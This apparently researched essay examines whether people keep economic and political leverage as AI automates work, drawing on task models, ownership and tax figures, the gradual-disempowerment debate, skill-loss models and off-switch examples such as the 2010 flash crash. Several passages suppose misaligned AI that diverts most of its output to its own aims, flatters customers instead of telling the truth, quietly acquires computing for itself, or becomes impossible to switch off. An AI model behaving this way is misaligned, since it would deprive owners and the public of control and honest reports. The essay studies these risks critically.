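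Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would limit the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may stay human, but only because computing power is more useful elsewhere. A therapist could keep seeing patients as long as the fee was less than the cost of the computing needed to treat them equally well.

That cost caps everyone's pay. If output keeps growing with computing power while total wages are capped, the labour share tends to zero, however many tasks people keep. People might keep half of all tasks by number and still earn a negligible part of income, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a taste for human company will preserve leverage.

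In a simple model, output before AGI is human work multiplied by machine work, so removing either leaves no output. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output becomes the sum of what computers and people produce. If everyone then stopped working, the economy would lose only what people had produced.

Restrepo gives figures that suggest how far off this could be. If human work is measured by the computing power needed to replace it, the labour share can't exceed human work's share of the combined computing power of people and machines. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computers at 10^21, using an estimate from 2023. Eight billion brains would then equal between 80,000 and 8 million times those computers, and the ceiling on the labour share would drop to half only after computing power had grown by that much. This range is very uncertain, since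 AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, but it suggests that we could know how to automate everything well before we have the hardware to do it.

If a shortage of computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually from one task to the next. If missing algorithms are the limit, firms can adopt each new one immediately, and the wages of people with a particular skill drop suddenly when AI can do the last task that needs it. Until then, their pay includes a premium because only they can do that task, so high and rising pay doesn't show that a group's position is safe.

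Restrepo is more optimistic about living standards. He shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it, although he thinks AI would help expand those supplies.

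### High wages attract automation

Korinek and Suh's main scenarios take the pace of automation as given. In practice, the more people earn from the last few tasks, the more anyone could gain by automating them. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, hoped that people might keep their share of income by learning ever more complex tasks, but came to doubt it after the economist Phil Trammell raised this objection. At the 90% line in the example above, workers earn 93% of the economy's output, so a company that automated even one of their tasks could make a fortune.

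*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) builds the objection into a model in which machines improve as they accumulate data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, because these hold output back. Capital's share of income therefore tends to 100%, even though each remaining human task becomes more valuable until machines take it over.

Some evidence suggests that firms target expensive workers when they automate. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) studied the US from 1980 to 2016 and found that automation displaced people from jobs that paid, on average, about 35% more than they could have earned elsewhere. This extra pay came from sources such as bargaining, licences and customary pay scales, so firms have tended to automate the jobs of workers who had already used their leverage to raise their pay. The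 support is only indirect, because the study excludes high pay for scarce skills, which is the kind bottleneck workers would receive.

However, wanting to automate a task doesn't make it possible. For decades, hospitals and care homes have had good reason to cut their wage bills, yet Jones and Tonetti still give helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as an example of work that may need people for decades more. The objection makes it less likely that a few human tasks will last for ever, but it doesn't show that people would lose leverage while those tasks remained.

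### A high labour share for a few people

The models so far also treat workers as interchangeable, so everyone can move into the remaining tasks and share the high wages. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which people differ in the most complex task they can do. As automation advances, workers whose most complex task has been automated earn only what it costs to have a machine do their work, while the shrinking number who can do more complex tasks earn more and more.

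The labour share would not show this. Suppose workers receive 93% of national income, but nine-tenths of that goes to 1% of them. The labour share would be the highest on record, yet most people would have almost no income to withhold and no work that anyone would miss. The top 1% would have a great deal of leverage, but they might not use it for everyone else. The labour share is useful evidence about human leverage only when combined with figures on how many people receive it.

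### Income and the power to stop production

Income is a poor measure of what a strike could do. In the task model, as long as even one task still needs people, output is zero if nobody works. With 99.9% of tasks automated, workers receive only 0.1% of income, but together they could still stop all production. The second view is therefore right that leverage lasts until the last task is automated, if leverage means the power to halt production.

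The difficulty is the word "together". The formula for output shows how much output different strikes would stop in the same economy as before, assuming that whoever stays at work can do any of the remaining tasks.

| Automated tasks | Labour share | Output lost if half of workers strike | Output lost if 99% of workers strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 48% | 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 8% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |

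In the last row, employers could lose 99 of every 100 workers and still keep 91% of output. The strike would be decisive only if nearly all of the remaining 1% joined it, and employers could afford to offer them almost anything to keep working. Restrepo writes that "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse" today, and that after AGI nobody would miss us. In this example, half of the workforce becomes dispensable before AGI, while there are still tasks that no machine can do.

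If one of the last tasks requires special skills that only 500 people have, nobody else can replace them, and those 500 can stop production alone. This situation is described by the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. Ten tasks done at 99% quality give a product worth about 90% of a perfect one, but if the quality of one task falls to zero, the product is worthless, even if the pay of the people doing that task is a tiny part of total costs.

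In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply together, each remaining task also becomes more valuable. Pay can therefore rise as automation spreads. They conclude that the usual measures of exposure to AI overstate how many workers it will displace. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains that these measures treat the effect on a job as proportional to the share of its tasks AI can do. Gans and Goldfarb argue that asking which tasks are the bottlenecks is more informative.

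They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be worthwhile, even if the machines improve gradually. A group of workers might therefore keep their leverage for years and then lose all their bottleneck tasks in a single reorganisation.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can do great harm. He is worried about someone using AI to attack the financial system or a virology lab, but the same reasoning applies to workers who refuse to do an essential job. A small group of such workers could use this leverage for ends that most people oppose, so the public shares in it only if they act on the public's behalf.

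Such power can also fade before the task is automated. Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model employers who can fill a vacancy with either a worker or a machine. In their model, the threat of automation holds down wages even when firms don't carry it out. The same could happen to the 500 specialists once their employer had a credible replacement.

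A worker's replacement doesn't have to be a machine, or as good as the original. Air traffic controllers account for a small part of the cost of flying, but airlines cannot operate safely without them. When about 13,000 American controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept a reduced service going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work. The controllers could disrupt most of the country's flights, but federal law barred government employees from striking, and the government could put up with the disruption for longer than the strikers could go without their jobs.

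## The view that ownership and law matter more than who does the work

The controllers lost partly because the law was against them. Law also determines who owns the machines, and some writers think ownership matters more for people's leverage than how much of the work the machines do. Davidson makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that AI may end up doing all the work and that wages may disappear, but he doesn't think humanity as a whole would lose its economic power as a result.

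### Who gets the income from AI's work

The argument starts with who receives the income. When a lender's AI approves a loan, the interest goes to the lender and eventually to its shareholders, because the AI owns nothing. If AI did every job on the same terms, labour's share of income would be zero, but people would still receive all the income as owners.

This conflicts with the earlier example of relative disempowerment, in which people received only 20% of income and AI operations spent most of the rest. Davidson doesn't see how AI would come to own so much. Competition might force owners to stop supervising their AI systems, but it wouldn't force them to give up the profits.

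A government might still let AI systems earn and keep wages, perhaps because people had come to sympathise with them. Davidson expects those wages to be low. Whenever an AI system earned more than the cost of the computing it ran on, someone could profitably build more computers and run more copies. Competition among the copies would push the wage down to roughly that cost, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. If their wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

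One commenter objected that similar reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition should hold their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage, and some AI systems might do the same. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall to running costs. AI wages might also be difficult to tax, because an AI system that bought extra computing for its own purposes could claim that it needed it for work, while a human employee can't easily pass off a holiday as a business expense.

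These problems arise mainly if the law lets AI own things. Davidson would want a person to ultimately own any company that AI runs, unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned, meaning it pursued what people actually wanted. On this view, a parliament could reduce people's leverage by changing company law, even if AI took over no more tasks.

### Handing over decisions

Davidson also objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat every decision handed to AI as a loss of control. Suppose the owners of the lender want to back sound small businesses, but their loan officers keep approving loans for friends. If an aligned AI took over the loan decisions, the owners would get more of what they wanted without making any more decisions themselves. Davidson thinks people are selfish and incompetent enough that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

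If he is right, the fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes, which Kulveit and colleagues propose to track, could rise while the owners gained control. The loan officers would lose control and the applicants never had any, so whether a handover increases "human control" depends on which people are meant.

### What today's owners would receive

Humanity could keep all the income while most people received hardly any of it. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that in the first quarter of 2026, households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6% of the corporate shares and mutual funds that American households own. The Federal Reserve puts the poorer half's holdings at 1.1%, which leaves 87.3% for the richest tenth. The figures cover privately held corporations as well as publicly traded ones, according to the Federal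 Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*.

For example, suppose 100 households have an average income of $100,000, all of it from shares, which are divided as they are now. The last column adds a 50% tax on that income, and the government divides the revenue equally among the households.

| Households, by wealth | Share of equities | Income per household | Income per household with the tax |
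|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10 | 87.3% | $873,000 | $486,500 |
| Next 40 | 11.6% | $29,000 | $64,500 |
| Poorest 50 | 1.1% | $2,200 | $51,100 |

Without the tax, half of the households would be destitute even though the economy was no poorer than before. Growth would help, but for a household in the poorest group that used to earn $40,000, the economy would have to become about 18 times as large before the household's shares replaced its wages.

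Wealth is also very unequal within the richest tenth. McGeever's *ROI-Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending* reports that the wealthiest 1% own more than half of all household equity, so one of the 100 households would receive over $5 million. wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich* reports that the richest 0.1%, about 137,000 households, held $16.15 trillion in shares and funds in the second quarter of 2026. That was roughly 44 times the $370 billion or so held by the poorer half of the country, some 68 million households.

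The figure for the poorer half is uncertain. Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn* puts it at 0.6% for the second quarter, little more than half the first-quarter figure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, the underlying survey takes place only every three years, and statisticians estimate the quarters since the last one. The drop may therefore not reflect a real change in what people own. At 0.6%, the poorest households in the example would get $1,200 each.

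Retirement accounts make the picture somewhat less extreme. The Federal Reserve counts defined-contribution pensions, whose value depends on how the saver's investments perform, separately from shares. The top 0.1% hold 1.2% of these pensions (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026), and the rest of the top 1% hold 10.6% (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements*, 2026). Together they hold under 12%, compared with about half of all shares. But the poorer half of households still holds only 2.3% of total wealth (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). If income followed total wealth, each of the 50 poorest households would receive $4,600. Even that is probably too high, because much of what ordinary families own is the house they live in.

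Ownership will not necessarily spread by itself. The group between the 50th and 90th percentiles held 21.2% of shares and funds in the third quarter of 2002, and its portion has almost halved since then. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT was released.

### Taxing the owners

The tax in the table would end poverty. It should also be popular, since 90 of the 100 households would be better off with it than with their shares alone. A democracy in which votes still counted would probably adopt something like it.

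However, the poorest half would then get 98% of their income from the government. To avoid having to redistribute every year, Davidson proposes that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, and a later government could end it only by taking their property, which is harder than cutting a benefit.

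This addresses the problem of dependence better than an annual payment does, but it has to come early. Voters can press for such a law most effectively while the government still needs their work and taxes. If they wait until wages are gone, they will be asking a small group of owners to give up property when they have little to offer in return.

### Losing influence to a few people, or to nobody

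Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that states may lose their reasons to look after citizens whose work has no value. He expects power to concentrate among a fairly small number of officials, executives and owners, but doubts that those people would lose power too. He guesses that a scenario in which researchers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

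He reasons that a few countries and companies would matter, and that dozens of people run them. Truthful AI advisers would warn these people if they were about to lose control. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who cheated could expect the others to retaliate, which would make agreements easier to keep.

Another *Gradual Disempowerment* author, commenting on Davidson's notes, replied that leaders might foresee AI taking over and accept it. A ruler could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders took such deals, others would have to follow or fall behind in the meantime. Leaders could also fail to cooperate because they couldn't agree on how to divide the gains. These are plausible reasons for rivalry between governments to go badly, but even so, it is much less likely that everyone loses influence than that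 most people do.

For someone in the poorest half, it would make little difference at first whether a few thousand people held power or no one did, since neither her work nor her savings would give her any leverage. But a small ruling group could later decide to share its power, and others might persuade or overthrow it. If AI systems had displaced the rulers as well, people might be unable to reverse the change. A measure of "human control" that treats all people as one group would record a disaster only if the rulers had been displaced too.

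### Objections that hold even if AI does as it is told

Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit argues that people who live on capital income or tax-funded payments depend on the state more than they did as workers. Davidson wondered why, since nobody's property is safe today without courts and police. Another commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems a good reply, and it requires only that a government has obedient AI and doesn't need its citizens.

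David Duvenaud, also an author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the political side of this argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025). "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says, because governments have had to let people move around and organise their own affairs so that they could get to work and do their jobs. If governments no longer needed workers, Duvenaud expects that protest would become a threat they couldn't tolerate, because perhaps 30% or 40% of people would have nothing else to do all day. A state might then restrict political freedom because its citizens had become too effective as activists.

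But a government with a vastly richer economy could also pay people enough to keep the peace, and at first that would be cheap. Duvenaud accepts this, and expects people to live in luxury for a long time before a shortage of land or energy turns their relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. By then, an acre that supports a few dozen people might be able to support the computing for millions of digital minds, and the government might come to regard the people as a waste of space. He admits he has no decisive argument that people would eventually lose even a small income.

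Kulveit's historical example is the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example is a good warning to individual owners, because shares in today's companies may be worth little if new AI companies take their business. Kulveit doubts that savers could protect themselves by buying a bit of everything while the economy was changing so fast. When the exchange took place, most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, who owned the factories. For humanity as a whole to lose out in the same way, AI systems would have to own the new companies. Until they do, the example supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth.

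Kulveit prefers the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a great deal of control over the money its predecessors collected. The king now has almost none, though the authority is still named after him. Owners of AI companies might likewise nominally receive an income without being able to direct it. But another commenter observed that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That history looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible concessions than a gradual loss that nobody noticed.

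Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. He therefore expects them to serve the state as an institution, and the people at the top might then end up approving whatever the systems proposed. Davidson replies that leaders should foresee this and change the systems' goals, and that a system loyal to the state ought to pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

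Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks people could gradually lose influence even if all AI met that standard, but he agrees that they wouldn't if alignment meant carrying out what humanity would want on reflection. Davidson thinks that if AI met even the lower standard, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

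### Objections that need misaligned AI

Ownership may be worth very little to someone who can't follow what her AI system is doing, unless the system reliably does what she would have wanted. The most detailed scenario of this kind comes from Davidson himself, who wanted to see how far he could take the other side's argument. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and anyone who wants to keep up must use systems that give their owners a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of what they produce to the systems' own aims. None of these systems tries to seize power. People get used to the arrangement, and those who object fall behind.

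People in this scenario might still own everything on paper. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but doubts it would last, because millions of AI researchers could spend years improving alignment while it unfolded. He also thinks society could respond to such problems as they appeared.

The author who raised the hundred-year deal thinks competition may keep misaligned AI in use even after researchers know how to build better systems, because firms that use safe AI will lose customers if it is much slower or less capable than unsafe AI. Davidson considers a milder version in which companies could make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and nobody gets a clear warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks the risk is small, partly because the companies' own staff would want the truth.

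The argument that humanity as a whole could lose influence thus relies heavily on AI being misaligned in some way, but the argument that most people could lose influence doesn't depend on misalignment.

### Supervising AI as a job

Davidson and his critics assume that human work eventually becomes worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity or the internet and predict that as it takes over tasks, more and more of people's work will consist of telling it what to do and checking the results. Factory work changed similarly when machines took over manual tasks, and many factory workers now monitor assembly lines or deal with faults.

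They don't think a person should approve every decision, because that would be so slow that firms would either lose to less careful rivals or have the person approve decisions without checking them. They favour controls that engineers already use elsewhere, such as regular audits, limits on what a system can access, and automatic stops like those that halt trading when share prices crash. The share of tasks done by AI would not reflect this kind of control, just as it does not reflect the power of the manager who sets the lender's cut-off.

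Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, explains why checking AI's work might take so much effort. If an AI agent that gets 70% of its tasks right always fails on the same 30%, a firm can automate the rest without checking it. If it fails unpredictably, someone has to check every task. Narayanan's team found that models released over about two years became far more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. He adds that writing and fixing code was perhaps a third of software engineers' work even before AI. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks AI may be increasing both.

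He compares these workers to crane operators, who control the machine that does the lifting. The comparison is apt, but a crane operator doesn't choose what gets built. People who supervise AI for an employer have leverage only while they are hard to replace. Owners and managers would still decide what the work was for.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do the most to keep people in control, because AI that makes too many mistakes is bad for business. This should work when mistakes cost the firm money, but it works less well when they harm other people, as in the early meatpacking and steamboat industries. For those cases they rely on regulation. Their argument also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. They accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few other jobs to be like that. Narayanan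 said in his 2026 talk that the framework holds "unless and until" something such as self-improving AI breaks with the past. How well people now supervise AI inside firms is an empirical question.

The 2025 essay held that people could stay in control without drastic policy interventions, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They also want society to become better at withstanding accidents and misuse, rather than relying mainly on alignment.

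They don't want to protect every obstacle that slows AI down. For example, they ask whether regulators could speed up drug trials, since AI may discover medicines faster than anyone can test them. Faster trials could save many lives. But a slow trial also lets doctors, patients and officials refuse to go ahead, so a reform that removed the delay would need to preserve that power.

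## The view that dependence on automated decisions matters more than their share

On this view, people keep control of AI only as long as they can manage without it, and the share of decisions that AI makes matters much less. Similarly, doctors and officials can turn down a new drug during a slow trial partly because patients can manage without it for a while longer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose that ability in stages. At first AI writes emails and handles paperwork. Later it runs projects, departments and supply chains, at a pace that only more AI can match. Managers try to check its decisions but can't keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Eventually, switching the systems off would cut people off from their livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would. Competition drives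 each step, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue.

Two years earlier, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) similarly argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that a company or a piece of infrastructure could become so complicated under AI management that only AI could operate it.

### How a small share can be decisive

Suppose the lender from the earlier example has people handle all 1,000 applications again and uses AI only to check applicants' identities. Each check would take an employee five minutes, so AI does 83 of about 1,533 hours of work a month, or 5%, and decides none of the loans. But the lender can't legally pay out money without the check. Switching off the AI would add 83 hours of staff work a month if employees can still do the check by hand. If nobody has done it for years and training takes three months, switching off the AI would hold up $327 million of lending,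 even though its share of the work is the same 5%.

The cost of withdrawal is roughly what a firm loses each day without the system, multiplied by the number of days before people or another system can take over. The share of tasks that AI does includes neither number. The cost can rise while the share stays the same, because the last people who remember how to do the job retire. The identity check is a bottleneck task like those the second view relies on, except that people have given it up.

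However, people can control something without being able to switch it off. No modern city could do without electricity for a month, yet governments regulate its price and engineers replace coal plants with wind farms while the grid keeps running. The lender could likewise run a rival's identity checker alongside its own for a week and then change over, so it would depend on AI without depending on any particular AI system.

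So the argument also has to show that people couldn't steer the systems while they were running. Hendrycks and colleagues argue this because they expect commerce to outpace human understanding, but that is a forecast, and it is much harder to establish than the harm a shutdown would cause. Dependence might also just shift leverage from one group of people to another. If every lender relied on one company's identity checker, that company could raise its prices or refuse to serve a lender it disliked.

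### A model of lost skill

Skill loss is the easiest part of this argument to measure. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, build a mathematical model of it and report a threshold at about 0.85. The model has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1: people's skill *H*, the fraction of tasks they delegate to AI, *D*, and AI's capability *K*. Skill and delegation change as follows:

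Rate of change of *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Rate of change of *D* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do and forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others already delegate. The other Greek letters set the strength of each effect.

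The equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or lose all their skill and delegate everything, depending on where they start. The first outcome stays stable until *K* reaches 1. The figure of 0.85 comes instead from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, in which random variation pushes people into dependence at a lower *K*.

| AI capability (*K*) | Average human skill at the end |
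|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues place the threshold where skill falls most steeply. It ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model's other settings. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8, so the steepest fall comes soon after AI overtakes them. A different starting skill would probably move the threshold too.

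To measure *K* in the real world, the paper divides AI's scores by those of human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. A *K* of 0.85 therefore means that AI scores 85% as well as experts on average, not that it does 85% of tasks. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If skills collapsed at 0.85, the world would have passed that point more than three years ago.

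### The task share implied by the model

In this model, *D* is the share of tasks, and the equations imply a tipping point for it as well. Suppose that people forget as fast as they learn (α = β) and that other people's delegation influences them as strongly as AI's advantage does (γ = δ). Ignoring the tiny ε and setting both rates of change to zero gives *D* = *H* − *K* and *D* = (1 − *H*)/(2 − *H*), which together determine the tipping point.

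| AI capability (*K*) | Human skill at the tipping point | Tasks delegated at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 72% | 22% |
| 0.85 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 2.5% |

People with the skill in the second column eventually become completely dependent if they delegate slightly more than the share in the third column, but recover if they delegate slightly less. As AI improves, a smaller share is enough to cause complete dependence, as the fourth view would suggest.

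But it is hard to believe that people who hand over 8% of their work will end up unable to do any of it, and calculators have had no such effect. Park and colleagues explain the calculator case by adding a setting for scope, the range of tasks a technology can take over, which isn't in the two equations. They set it at 1% for calculators and 70% for current AI in their main simulations. Although the 70% resembles a task share, it is an assumption of the model and not evidence of where a threshold lies.

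### Evidence that skills fade

People lose skills they stop using. In one experiment the paper cites, students who had practised with GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did no worse than those who had practised without AI. In another study, experienced doctors used AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After 12 weeks, their detection rate without AI was 21% lower than before.

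These studies show that skills can fade quickly, but they don't show a threshold. Park and colleagues fit a forgetting rate to one result from each study, which is too little to test the shape of the model. Their larger test follows school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The model fits well, but this test uses only the first equation, which doesn't contain *K*, so the fit is not evidence for or against the threshold of 0.85. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

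The most important claim for human leverage is that people could hardly ever recover the lost skill. Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. They calculate that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 steps. But with no delegation, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, their own equation gives ln(102)/(0.05 × 1.01), or about 92 steps, which is less than half the length of one simulation. The larger figure doesn't seem to account for learning speeding up as skill returns.

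So even in this model, people could relearn what they had lost if they could manage without the system in the meantime. A bank might train new clerks in a year, but its customers would still need their payments processed during that year.

People would keep some of their skill if they practiced regularly. With *K* at 0.9, doing a fifth of tasks without AI raises final skill in the simulations from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper presents this as a 92% improvement, but people still end up with less than a third of full skill. Doing two-fifths of tasks without AI raises final skill to 0.53.

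### Scoring firms by their automated decisions

Exam scores say little about who decides things in a firm. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, comes closer by scoring firms on how much of their decision-making they automate. The index is a tool for investors, and this "decision automation rate" is one of six scores that go into it. The survey that accompanies the index uses these bands:

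| Recurring decisions | Score |
|---|---|
| People make all of them | 1 |
| AI assists with under 10% | 3 |
| AI recommends 10–30%, and people approve | 5 |
| AI makes 30–55%, and people can override it | 7 |
| AI makes over 55%, and people review only exceptions | 9 |

Barr set the bands by judgement, without evidence that anything changes at 55%, and in the main scoring guide the top band starts at 60% instead. Barr has not yet done the planned study of whether independent analysts would give the same scores. In a small pilot, analysts' agreement on how to rank firms was 0.68 for this score, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for three scores that are more objective. Firms rarely disclose how many decisions they automate, so outsiders have to guess from filings and product announcements.

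The bands also combine the share of decisions with the authority to make them, so a firm where AI recommends 70% of decisions and a person carefully approves each one fits no band. The index is designed to find profitable opportunities, so it treats more automation as better. None of the survey's 25 questions covers how long the firm could operate with its AI switched off, though part of the last one concerns reliance on a single supplier.

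### Stock trading and the flash crash

Computers were making a large share of stock trading decisions long before language models existed. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second, and nobody approves individual trades. Estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) put it at roughly 55% of US share trading by volume. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues put it at almost half in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*. These figures are rough because high-frequency trading has no legal definition.

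Algorithmic trading also includes trades that fund managers have already decided on and use algorithms only to carry out, for example by splitting a large order into small ones. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* reports that about 63% of hedge funds in a 2025 survey used algorithms for more than half of the value they traded, but a person may still have chosen what to buy.

High-frequency traders also tend to hold shares very briefly and own few at the end of the day. They can therefore do half the trading and still have hardly any votes at shareholder meetings.

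On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, according to WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report*. Most of the fall took only minutes. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later found that a large investor had used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts that follow the value of the market. The algorithm set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

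As prices fell, many other automated systems stopped trading, which their owners had programmed them to do. That left so few buyers that some shares sold for a cent. An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall there. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., some 20 minutes after the worst of the crash began. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

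This gives the dependence view some support. The market stopped working properly when the systems withdrew, because there weren't enough people ready to take their place. But people were soon back in control, and they changed the rules. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began to replace these circuit breakers with price bands that block trades too far from the recent price. They also lowered the triggers for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. Those halts stopped trading four times in March 2020.

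Regulators imposed these limits without having to understand each algorithm, and they kept the benefits of automation. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

Pauses can also do harm. According to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, the Bank of England found that pauses on the Chicago exchange might have amplified a sudden crash in the pound in October 2016. An off switch is also useful only if people know which system to turn off. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out which software was sending the faulty orders.

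### A lender that automates nine loans in ten

Upstart, a US online platform that arranges loans for banks and other investors, has taken automation further than the stock market has. The company reported that around 90% of its loans in 2024 were fully automated, with no Upstart staff involved from the customer's first request to the end of the process. This figure counts completed loans, so it doesn't show how many refusals were automatic or how much of the money was lent without human review.

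Even so, people kept considerable leverage over those loans. The banks that use Upstart set their own lending criteria, and investors decide how much money to provide. AI's high share of the decisions did not stop investors from withdrawing their money. When interest rates rose, many pulled back, and the number of loans fell by about 61% in 2023, although the platform still automated most of the loans that remained.

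### Whether the same limits would work for AI agents

A trading program can only place and cancel orders, and a loan model can only approve, refuse or price a loan. The damage from a bad decision can spread, but it starts in one kind of transaction, where the owner knows to look for it. AI agents can carry out long and varied jobs with ordinary software, so a lender could use them to answer customers, write code, chase late payments and choose suppliers. The lender could restrict each agent to one job, but if they all ran on the same model, a fault in that model or a dispute with the company that supplies it could stop every job at once.

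Rules for share prices and loans are also easy to write, because a price is either inside its band or outside it, and a borrower either repays or doesn't. Some rules for agents would be just as simple, such as a spending cap or a ban on opening certain files. A rule for detecting a bad hiring policy or a misleading report to the board is much harder to write, because the harm may take years to appear.

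In trading, people may be writing fewer of the rules that programs follow. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, report that the share of AI content in patent applications for algorithmic trading rose from 19% in 2017 to over 50% in each year since 2020. They expect people to stay involved in large decisions about where to invest. Circuit breakers would still work, because they limit price moves no matter how a program chose its trades.

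Regulation may arrive more slowly outside trading. According to ICMA's *Artificial intelligence regulatory developments tracker*, European regulators issued new guidance on supervising algorithmic trading in February 2026. The next month, EU governments backed a delay of up to 16 months to the rules for high-risk AI, a category that includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

How useful an off switch is depends on the job. A 15-minute halt in share trading does little lasting harm, and the main US exchanges already close every weekend. Someone who can't get a loan today can usually apply again next week. But a grid operator that used agents to balance supply and demand couldn't switch them off for even five minutes unless its staff or a second system could take over at once. That would be true even if the agents made only a small share of the operator's decisions.

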